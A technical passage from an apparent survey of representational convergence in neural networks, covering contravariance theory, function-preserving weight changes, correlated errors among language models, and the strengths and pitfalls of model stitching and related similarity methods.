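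$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(\text{not }S\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid \text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}$$

The middle fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. As a made-up example, suppose someone gives S a probability of 20% before seeing the scores, and half of all pairs with similar representations reach 90%. If 40% of dissimilar pairs also reach 90%, the ratio is 1.25 and the probability of S rises only to 24%. If just 2% of dissimilar pairs do, the same scores give a ratio of 25 and raise the probability to 86%.

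Equal scores alone are little evidence that two networks share representations. Two networks that guess at random among ten categories will both score about 10%, whatever their representations look like. High scores on a difficult benchmark could be better evidence. Philosophers of science argue similarly that a successful theory is probably near the truth, because a false one would need a miracle to predict so much correctly. Both arguments have the same weak point, since they require showing that success is improbable without shared representations in one case and approximate truth in the other.

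### Why success might require a shared representation

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence. One can read each as a reason to think that capable networks rarely have dissimilar representations.

The *multitask scaling hypothesis* is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, because every training example and every task rules some out. Huh and colleagues count predicting the next word of a text as a large collection of tasks, which would greatly narrow the representations available to language models. They credit the underlying idea, that harder goals have fewer solutions, to Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who call it the *contravariance principle*.

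If every network that can name a thousand kinds of object can also tell a circle from a square, then the networks that can do the harder task are a subset of those that can do the easier one. But a smaller set of solutions isn't necessarily a more similar set. Suppose one number describes each network's representation, and four networks solve an easy task, with values of 0, 5, 5 and 10. The average difference between two of them is 5. If only the networks at 0 and 10 can solve a harder task, the average difference rises to 10. Concluding that harder tasks make representations more similar therefore requires a further assumption, that difficulty removes the outlying solutions in particular.

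Huh and colleagues also limit the argument to systems that must perform well on many tasks. They write that for a special purpose, there may be shortcuts that have little to do with reality. For instance, a network could do well at recognising cows by detecting grass. The multitask argument therefore gives little reason to infer shared representations from success on a single narrow benchmark.

The *capacity hypothesis* is that bigger models are more likely to converge than smaller ones. If one representation is best for a given training objective, a large network is more likely to be able to express it. Two large networks should then both end up near that representation, while two small ones learn different approximations of it. The argument assumes enough data, effective training, and a single best representation. The last assumption is close to the point in dispute.

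The third pressure, the *simplicity bias hypothesis*, deals with a problem the other two leave open. Huh and colleagues concede that two networks can compute the same outputs on the training data and still have distinct internal representations. They argue that training favours simple fits, which would stop a network with a billion adjustable connections from learning a needlessly complicated one. Some of this bias is deliberate, as with *weight decay*, which penalises large connection strengths (*weights*), but some seems to arise without any such penalty. They add that the bias gets stronger as networks grow, so large networks should end up in a smaller region of possible solutions.

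The argument depends more on the simplicity bias than its place at the end of the list suggests, because tasks and capacity mostly limit which function a network computes. Something else has to determine how the network computes it.

### Turning contravariance into theorems

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to show that hard tasks force networks to form similar representations. They distinguish two kinds of match between layers. Two layers are *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's vectors into the other's, without losing information, for every input in the task. They are *strongly aligned* if the individual units also match one to one, up to rescaling.

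Their first theorem is that weak alignment on both sides of a nonlinear step implies strong alignment for the units that the next layer uses. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a *ReLU* unit, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its output has a kink where the unit switches on. If the next layer uses the unit, the kink appears there too, and no linear map can remove it or create a new one. So if two networks match up to a linear map before and after the step, their kinks must lie in the same places, and their units must correspond.

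The number of matched units depends on the difficulty of the task. Let m be the smallest number of units in the layer that any network of that design must use to solve the task to a given accuracy, and let d be the width of the layer. Then

$$\text{share of matched units}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}$$

If a task forces networks to use 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the units match. Yamins and Nayebi call a second theorem *zippering*. If the networks' final layers are weakly aligned and every earlier layer is *minimal* (roughly, has no redundant units), the match extends backwards one layer at a time. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings.

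If this applied to real networks, it would make the denominator of the likelihood ratio very small. But the premise is much stronger than an equal score. The final layers must match on every input, up to a linear map, whereas equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. Yamins and Nayebi also leave open whether real networks are minimal and whether training might steer them towards the exceptional settings. They think minimality is plausible because the layers of real networks are fairly narrow relative to what the tasks demand, and because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra units. As far as their paper reports, nobody has measured m for a large model, but they list possible methods, such as removing units until performance falls.

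Some experimental results fit what Yamins and Nayebi expect. They cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. In that work, harder tasks made the dynamics of separately trained networks more similar, even as their weights became more different.

Strong alignment means that two networks have the same kinds of unit, but possibly different numbers of copies of each. Copies change the distances between inputs, so Yamins and Nayebi accept that two strongly aligned networks can have arbitrarily different similarity tables, and therefore low scores on RSA and CKA. They also distinguish their claim from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task, while the hypothesis concerns networks that learned different tasks in the same world. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less similarity between networks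 of the second kind.

### One function, many representations

The case against the inference starts from the fact that a benchmark only scores outputs. Take two small networks that each receive two numbers, multiply them by a table of hidden weights W₁ to get a representation, and then multiply that by a table of readout weights W₂ to get the output:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights W₁ | diag(1, 1) | diag(10, 0.1) |
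| Readout weights W₂ | diag(1, 1) | diag(0.1, 10) |
| Output for the input (x, y) | (x, y) | (x, y) |
| Representation of (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Representation of (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Representation of (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) |
| Nearest neighbour of (0, 0) | (1, 0), at distance 1 | (0, 2), at distance 0.2 |

Here diag(10, 0.1) multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1. Network B's readout undoes this exactly, so the two networks give identical outputs for every input. But the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is different in each network, and linear CKA over the three inputs is 0.46. CCA is 1 because invertible linear maps don't change it, so this is a counterexample only for measures that depend on distances or neighbours.

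Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how general this is for networks of the same kind, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. Any invertible table Q gives another solution, since replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. That doesn't cover every case, because the training data may also contain variation that is irrelevant to the task, and there may be directions in which the training inputs never vary at all. A network can let irrelevant variation into its hidden layer as long as the readout cancels it. Braun and colleagues derive formulas for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error, and pick out four classes of solution:

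| Class | What the weights minimise besides training error | Do the training data fix the similarity table? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | the size of the overall map, W₂W₁ | no |
| Minimum representation-norm | the size of the hidden representations plus that of the readout weights | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | the size of both sets of weights | yes |

"Size" means the sum of squared entries. The similarity table lists the inner product of every pair of hidden representations, so RSA and linear CKA both depend on the table.

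General linear and least-squares solutions differ only in how they treat directions that were absent from the training inputs, so both can represent the training data in the same wide range of ways. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues took the task of linking items to their places in a hierarchy and chose optimal weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the outline of an elephant. The network solved the task perfectly, but its similarity table had no trace of the hierarchy.

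Within each of the two minimum-norm classes, representations can differ only by rotation or reflection, so they share the same similarity table. The table generally differs between the two classes, although it is the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. On the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm solution's table reflected the hierarchy, while the minimum weight-norm solution's table also reflected similarities among the raw inputs.

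### Which advantages select a representation?

Braun and colleagues then test whether low error on new data, robustness to input noise or robustness to weight noise could push a network into the classes with a fixed similarity table.

Low error on new data doesn't do it. The condition for the lowest possible error on a second dataset involves only the product W₂W₁, so it leaves open how the network divides the work between its two layers. Robustness to input noise fails for much the same reason. If one adds independent random noise of variance σ² to each input, the expected loss is

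$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2+\text{constant}$$

This favours least-squares solutions, whose representations are still almost arbitrary. In the example above, networks A and B have the same product, so input noise harms both equally.

Noise in the weights is different, because it affects each layer separately. With noise levels scaled to keep the formula simple, the expected loss over P training inputs, which make up the columns of X, is

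$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+\text{constant}\right)$$

Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this, and the training data fix their similarity table. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the second hidden weight changes network A's second output by 1%, from y to 1.01y. In network B, the same error changes the weight from 0.1 to 0.11, and the readout multiplies it by 10, so the output changes by 10%. Network B is fragile because it depends on large weights to compensate for small ones. Its squared weights sum to 200.02, against 4 for network A.

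If networks A and B compute the same function with different representations, they must get the same score on any benchmark that depends only on outputs. The likelihood ratio between "has A's representation" and "has B's" is therefore exactly 1, so the score is no evidence for either. Harder benchmarks, or more of them, would not change this, because they narrow down which function a network computes but not how it implements that function.

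That doesn't show that trained networks are often like B. The likelihood ratio depends on how often training produces each kind of solution, and Braun and colleagues deliberately leave out the training method. They note that their results fit well with the view that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to find solutions with small weights. This explanation is fairly close to Huh and colleagues' simplicity bias, but more specific. If separately trained networks share representations, the likely reason is a preference for small or robust weights, rather than success at the task alone.

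### Does this carry over to nonlinear networks?

Networks without a nonlinear step are a drastic simplification, so Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Starting from small weights, it learned similar representations for images of the same digit. They then adjusted the network until its representations of 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants, while requiring its predicted label for every training image to stay the same.

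They also changed ReLU networks in ways that leave a network's function exactly as it was, at least on the kind of input it was trained on. They added units that the readout ignores, duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights of both copies, scaled units' incoming weights up and outgoing weights down, or altered weights that respond only to directions absent from the training images. In tests on networks from eight random starting points, none of these changes raised the error on new images when there was little or no noise. Noise in the weights harmed the scaled, duplicated and padded networks more than the originals. Noise in the inputs harmed only the networks with altered responses to absent directions. The linear theory predicts this pattern.

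In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) give a more general account for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They show that a broad class of function-preserving weight changes affects the hidden representation only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. These changes can greatly alter distances. For example, 100 copies of a unit multiply distances along that unit's direction by 10, just as the weight of 10 does in network B.

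Their smallest example is the XOR task, in which the network must detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Ordinary training from random starting weights produced six distinct solutions with two hidden units each. These fell into two families that solved the task with different functions, and the similarity tables of networks from opposite families were almost uncorrelated. This counts against the inference more than the elephants do, because nobody designed these networks to differ. But XOR is an easy task, and the contravariance principle predicts a wide spread of solutions for easy tasks.

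Theiss and colleagues then added spare hidden units. With these, two networks that computed exactly the same function could have almost uncorrelated similarity tables, and two that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. They split each table into an *essential* part, which comes from features needed to compute the function, and an *auxiliary* part, which comes from everything else. In one case, a network's essential part was almost uncorrelated with the table of a network from the other family, but its auxiliary part matched that table almost perfectly and made the two networks look alike.

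This counts against the capacity hypothesis, because the freedom to vary the representation grows with the number of spare units. A larger network may be more likely to find the best function, but it also has more ways to implement that function. However, Theiss and colleagues find that choosing the smallest weights can again lead to a single similarity table, in which each feature's influence reflects its contribution to the function. Whether large networks converge therefore depends on whether the simplicity bias grows faster than the freedom to vary the representation. Mathematics alone doesn't settle this for networks with billions of weights.

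### Similar representations guarantee more than similar outputs do

The reverse inference is safer. Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity, while the converse fails. Their definitions are about information. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task Y if, once one of them is known, the other adds nothing about Y:

$$H(Y\mid Z_1)=H(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2)=H(Y\mid Z_2)$$

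Here H(Y | Z₁) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z₁ is known. Z₁ and Z₂ are representationally similar if the same holds with the input X in place of Y. Suppose X is a photograph and Y is a fixed function of it, such as the species of the animal it shows. If Z₁ and Z₂ contain the same information about the whole photograph, they must contain the same information about the species. The converse is not true, because one network might keep the species and the background colour while another keeps the species and the animal's pose. The two networks could label every animal identically and still differ in most of what they represent.

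If two representations are functionally similar on a detailed task, such as naming dog breeds, they must also be functionally similar on any coarser task whose answers follow from the detailed ones, such as telling dogs from cats. Almudévar and Ortega checked this on photographs with 100 fine categories, grouped into 20 broad ones. Pairs of representations almost always had functional similarity scores at least as high for the broad categories as for the fine ones.

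They then tested the main result on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models, measuring functional similarity by stitching. The share of pairs whose stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. But many pairs with low representational similarity also kept more than 95%, so high accuracy after stitching is weak evidence that two representations are similar.

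Braun and colleagues show that networks with the same representation can compute different functions. This is compatible with Almudévar and Ortega's claim because the two groups use "functional" differently. Almudévar and Ortega ask what an ideal readout could extract from each representation, while Braun and colleagues look at what each network's actual readout produces. Two networks with identical representations can give opposite answers if one has its "dog" and "cat" labels swapped, even though their representations would support the same answers.

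The proof also assumes that a network always gives the same representation for the same input. In the version with a restricted family of maps, applying two permitted maps in a row must give another permitted map. The experiments covered only vision models trained with labels, and compared convolutional networks with each other and simple fully connected networks with each other. They included no transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

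### Do item-by-item answers say more than total scores?

A total score is about the coarsest possible measurement of behaviour. Two networks' answers to each question are more detailed, and by Almudévar and Ortega's argument, a match on a more detailed measurement should be stronger evidence. However, the comparison has to allow for chance, because two accurate networks will often agree simply by both being right.

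If two independent networks are each right on 90% of the questions, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore match in being right or wrong on 82% of the questions. *Error consistency*, a measure that Robert Geirhos and colleagues developed to compare image classifiers with people, expresses agreement relative to this baseline:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

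Here a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies, c_exp is the agreement expected by chance and c_obs is the agreement observed. If the two networks actually match on 95% of the questions, κ is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. In numbers of questions, out of 1,000:

| | Independent networks | Networks that match on 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 875 |
| Only one right | 180 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 75 |

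Both pairs have the same total scores, but the second pair shares 75 of each network's 100 mistakes, while the first shares 10. Item-by-item answers therefore contain information that the totals lack. Comparing them becomes less reliable as scores approach the maximum. At 99% accuracy, each network makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 questions, so one more shared mistake raises κ by about 0.1.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two faults in error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Their own measure, *CAPA*, has the same form as κ but uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from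 its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The sums run over the n questions and each question's options. The chance term assumes that each model gives its average probability to the correct option and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, using questions from two broad collections of hard problems, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that models derived from one another would not drive the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that question difficulty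 explains the trend.

A drawback of CAPA is that it depends on models' confidence as well as their preferred answers. By its formula, two identical models that give one option a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 agree only 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). If both became certain of the first option, agreement would rise to 100% even though neither had changed its preferred answer. Some of the trend could therefore reflect growing confidence, but probably not all of it, since Goel and colleagues found the same trend with other measures.

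Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. One dataset was again from Hugging Face, and the other from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford University.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
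| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, random choice among wrong options | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Two of Meta's models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, and the obvious cause is that one was built on the other. It is harder to explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of their shared errors, because Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

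They then used regression to separate several influences on agreement. On Hugging Face, models with the same architecture agreed on errors 7.6 percentage points more often, and models from the same developer 6.6 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these factors. On HELM, the regression predicts agreement of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The corresponding rise on Hugging Face is only about 5 points.

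### Why shared errors still fall short

Both studies found that more capable language models tended to fail in more similar ways, at least among models available by 2025. Goel and colleagues cite an argument by Geirhos and colleagues that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so similar mistakes can be a rough sign of similar mechanisms. Kim and colleagues are more cautious, mentioning evidence of similar representations across language models only as a possible explanation for their results.

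These error rates rule out independent errors between language models, but they don't rule out dissimilar representations. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often networks with dissimilar representations make the same errors, and they could share many. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so assuming a uniform choice among them sets the baseline for agreement too low. The models may also have learned the same false statement from common training data.

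Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make more accurate networks appear to share more of their errors, even if their representations are no more similar. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that two networks' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If each network is really wrong half the time, they will choose the same answer on about 34% of the questions that both are marked wrong on, which is close to the one third expected by chance. If each is really wrong only 10% of the time, the figure rises to about 73%, because most of the questions that both are marked wrong on are then ones that both answered correctly.

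Even two networks that give the same answer to every input can have different representations. Networks A and B from the earlier example match on every answer, including every mistake, but different inputs are neighbours in their representations.

Neither study examined the models' internal representations. The Hugging Face models are open, so researchers could check whether pairs that share more errors also have more similar representations, comparing only pairs that are alike in developer, architecture and accuracy.

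## What is shown when one network can work from another's representations?

Stitching makes one network answer from another's representations. This tests whether their representations are alike more directly than comparing their answers, which can match for many reasons. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* to find out whether separately trained image networks encode photographs in interchangeable ways.

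Take two networks, A and B, that each sort photographs into ten categories. A researcher then does the following:

1. Cut both networks after layer ℓ, and keep A's first half (the *sender*) and B's second half (the *receiver*).
2. Join the halves with a small trainable map s, which turns A's vectors into vectors of the size that B's second half takes as input.
3. Freeze both halves and train only s, on labelled photographs, until the combined network's answers are as accurate as possible.
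4. Measure the combined network's error on new photographs and subtract B's own error.

The result is the stitching penalty:

$$\text{penalty}_\ell(A\to B)=\min_{s\in\mathcal S}\ L\big(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le \ell}\big)-L(B)$$

Here L is the error and 𝒮 is the family of maps the researcher permits. If B alone mislabels 8% of the photographs and the stitched network mislabels 10%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. The penalty is negative if A's first half works better than the one it replaced, and it can differ between A to B and B to A. Similarity scores such as CKA are symmetric, so they can't show that one representation is better than another. The penalty also needn't depend on parts of a representation that the task doesn't use. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 random numbers to each of A's vectors would lower CKA, but s could discard them.

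The choice of 𝒮 matters because a sufficiently powerful s could do the classification itself. Researchers usually permit only a linear map plus a constant shift, and apply the same map at every location in an image or to every token in a transformer. To check that such a map is weak enough, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained, random network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they instead retrained all of the receiver's layers, the result could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. Stitching a network to itself is another useful control. The right map from a layer to itself leaves the representation unchanged, so no other layer should fit better.

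### The early results

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrid networks often came close to the accuracy of the originals. Early layers could be exchanged even when the sender had learned a different task. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights. For ResNet-20, a small image network, the stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the receiver at most layers, and the worst still reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Stitching worked better with wider networks.

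Bansal and colleagues, working independently, got similar results from a wider range of comparisons. Stitching together networks with different random seeds gave penalties of at most 3 points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, they stitched networks trained without labels into one trained with labels, and the penalties were at most 5 points. In a smaller version of that comparison, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

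Bansal and colleagues also found support for the "more is better" prediction. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Even a network trained only to tell animals from objects could supply the first half of one that sorted images into ten categories. They took all this as evidence that successful networks learn much the same representations.

Stitching can work without a trained map when both networks use Moschella and colleagues' relative representations, the lists of cosine similarities to shared anchors described earlier. In the earlier example, two vision models' layouts differ by a rotation, and the cat is at (0.8, 0.6) in one and (−0.6, 0.8) in the other. If the dog and the jellyfish are the anchors, the cat's relative representation is (0.8, −0.6) in both. A second half trained on such lists can therefore work with a new first half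 straight away. Moschella and colleagues did this with autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it.

The method trains no map on the task, so no map can make up for differences between the networks. But both networks must process the same anchors, and the receiver must have learned to use relative coordinates. The method therefore can't test an ordinary pair of trained networks without retraining part of one of them.

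### High accuracy between mismatched layers

A map trained for accuracy only has to produce vectors that lead the receiver to the right labels, and these can differ from the vectors the receiver normally gets. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of this when they stitched all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image networks, trying every layer of the sender with every layer of the receiver. Each sender layer worked well with all the receiver's layers at the same relative depth or earlier, even much earlier ones, although the researchers had expected it to fit only one or two layers at a similar depth.

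A fairly innocent explanation is that later layers discard everything except the category, which may be all that the stitched network needs. The alternative is that the map produces unnatural vectors that happen to work. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the mapped vectors were from those the receiver would normally get. These distances were usually larger than for a map trained to match those vectors, but not by enough to settle the question.

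Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, provide stronger evidence. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in the same network was that layer itself, and whether the most similar layer in another network was the one in the same position. They compared ordinary stitching with *direct matching*, which ignores the labels and fits the map to the receiver's own vectors:

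$$\min_{s\in\mathcal S}\ \mathbb E\,\big\lVert s(A_{\le i}(x))-B_{\le j}(x)\big\rVert$$

One can judge a direct match by the remaining distance or by the accuracy of the stitched network. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer. The bottom row shows how often guessing would pick it from ResNet-18's eight blocks or the transformer's twelve.

| Method | Same network: ResNet | Same network: transformer | Two networks: ResNet | Two networks: transformer |
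|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on the task | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

In about three out of four cases with the transformers, stitching trained on the task rated another layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. A usable similarity measure shouldn't do that. Every method did poorly on the between-network test, but that result is harder to interpret because two transformers might do similar work at different depths.

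Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to tell the receiver's usual vectors from unusual ones. These detectors could often separate the stitched vectors from the usual ones almost perfectly, even when the stitched network's accuracy was excellent. This also happened for some layers stitched to themselves, where training on the task started from the correct answer, a map that changed nothing, and moved the map away from it.

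Direct matching mostly avoided such vectors when it found a good match. Balogh and Jelasity also ran a test like Ding and colleagues', which compares each measure with differences in probe accuracy. Across three image datasets and two architectures, Spearman's rank correlations for direct matching, judged by accuracy, were between 0.86 and 0.98. However, direct matching can be too strict, because it is fitted to reproduce every part of the receiver's representation, including parts that the later layers barely use. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it ruined accuracy at several layers where a map trained on the task worked well.

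### Stitching colour patches and random noise

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) reports strange results. The researchers trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the map between them on colour patches without digits. The digit network alone classified 99% of digits correctly. The stitched network classified 100% of the colour patches correctly at every layer they tried.

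Next, Smith and colleagues removed the sender. They chose a random vector for each category, generated examples by adding noise to it, and fed these artificial representations through a trained map into a network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when they joined the networks before each of five blocks or before the final classifier. "Stylised" means a network trained on images repainted so that texture no longer reveals the category and the network must rely on shape.

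| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet → stylised | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

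The receiver in the second row had learned to recognise ten species of bird from spectrograms of their songs. With the right map, its final layer sorted photographs from ten ImageNet categories more accurately than it had sorted birdsong. Stitching failed in the last row, possibly because the stylised network was less accurate to begin with.

Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to clustering, and simple linear algebra supports this explanation. If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, as ten random vectors in a large space almost always are, some linear map sends them to any ten chosen vectors, including ten that the receiving network labels correctly. Tight clusters then give high accuracy whatever they represent. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely, so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

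Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) show in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* that if only a linear readout follows the cut, the lowest stitching error equals the lowest error of any linear readout from the sender. The receiver's representation does not affect this error. Stitching just before a final linear classifier therefore measures how good the sender is and does not indicate whether the two networks are alike.

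In another experiment, Smith and colleagues used the same digit network as sender and receiver but shifted the labels by one, so that the correct label for an image of a 7 was 8. Stitching still worked, especially at later layers. A network that can tell 7s from 8s must represent them differently, yet the map turned one representation into the other.

A defender of stitching could object that the receiver normally keeps the task it was trained on, whereas in these tests it had to sort colour patches or noise. Smith and colleagues made this change to ensure that the sender wasn't passing on any information about digits. They also ran a more ordinary test on coloured digits, where colour and shape each indicated the label. A receiver that had learned only from shape could work from the representations of a sender that had learned only from colour. But the sender might still have passed on some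 information about the digit's shape, even though it hadn't learned to use it.

### Testing what the sender treats as the same

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trace the problem to what each network ignores. Suppose A recognises cats by a coloured pixel planted in every cat photograph, and B recognises them by their shape. A may give nearly the same vector to a real cat photograph and to noise containing the same coloured pixel. B would treat the two quite differently, but ordinary stitching includes no such comparison.

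To bring out the difference, Athanasiadis and colleagues start from a noise image and adjust its pixels until A's vector for it almost equals A's vector for a real photograph. They do this for every training photograph, train the map on the resulting images with B's responses to them as the target, and test the stitched network on real photographs. If A and B ignore the same things, B responds similarly to an artificial image and the original photograph, and the map works. If not, the map learns targets that have little to do with the photographs.

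The test on CIFAR-10 used one receiver and four senders: the receiver itself, a network with another random seed, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network that relied on planted pixels. Ordinary stitching gave high similarity at deep layers for all four. Direct matching did too, so ignoring the labels doesn't solve this problem. With the artificial images, similarity fell more steeply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and it quickly fell to chance for the network that relied on planted pixels.

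In another test, the planted pixels were new to both networks, and only the map could learn them. Ordinary stitching exploited the pixels, but the new method largely prevented this. The new method also showed less similarity between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist *adversarial examples* (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) than earlier stitching had. Pairs in which both networks had this training remained the most similar.

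The method has a drawback as a test of convergence. Two networks could treat all real photographs alike and still score low because they differ on the artificial ones, which look nothing like their training data. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of true similarity to check against, and they tested only image classifiers.

### Swapping one variable

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole vector. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) proposes replacing only the part that affects behaviour. Its main example is a counting task, where a network reads between 1 and 20 items and must then produce the same number of response symbols. If network A has counted five items and network B three, putting A's count into B should make B produce five response symbols.

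The method learns a rotation (with a scale factor) for each network, which gathers the activity that matters for the task into a few coordinates and leaves the rest in others. If h_A and h_B are the two networks' vectors and the table D selects the shared coordinates, the new vector for B is

$$h_B^{\text{new}}=Q_B^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_B h_B+D\,Q_A h_A\big]$$

B keeps its own values in every coordinate D leaves out. Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions and on swaps within each network, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction. The swaps within a network make the rotations less likely to rely on activity that doesn't normally affect behaviour.

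In recurrent networks trained to count, these swaps needed at least four shared coordinates to work well, while ordinary stitching was nearly perfect with a map that passed on only two coordinates. Grant explains that a stitching map can use activity that had no effect on the sender's own behaviour, and that it needs to find only one vector that works for each response. Stitching can therefore be accurate even when the match it finds is much cruder than the networks' own way of counting.

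Swapping representations between networks can also reveal differences that similarity scores miss. CKA and RSA gave fairly high scores to the hidden layers of a recurrent network and a transformer that both counted correctly, but swapping between them mostly failed. Earlier work had found that the transformer recomputes the count at each step from everything it has read, so it has no running total to swap. Recurrent networks trained to count, to round the count, or to give its remainder when divided by four also represented numbers differently from one another.

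These networks are small and their tasks are simple, and for most large models nobody knows which variables to swap. But Grant applied the method to language models with 1.5 billion connection weights, comparing versions trained to be toxic with versions trained not to be. Swaps between two toxic models worked better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. He warns that the rotations may not completely separate relevant from irrelevant activity.

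### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Ordinary stitching needs labelled inputs, and direct matching needs both networks' vectors for the same inputs. Vec2vec, a method that Jha and colleagues (2025) present in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, needs neither. It works on *text embeddings*, the vectors that search systems use to represent whole passages. It starts with a collection of vectors from each of two embedding models, computed from different passages, with no information about which vectors have related meanings.

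The method trains translators between the two spaces to meet several conditions at once. A separate network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from the target model's real ones, and the translators are trained to make the two indistinguishable. Translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original, and translation must preserve the relations between vectors. For many pairs of models, a passage's translated vector was close to the target model's own vector for that passage.

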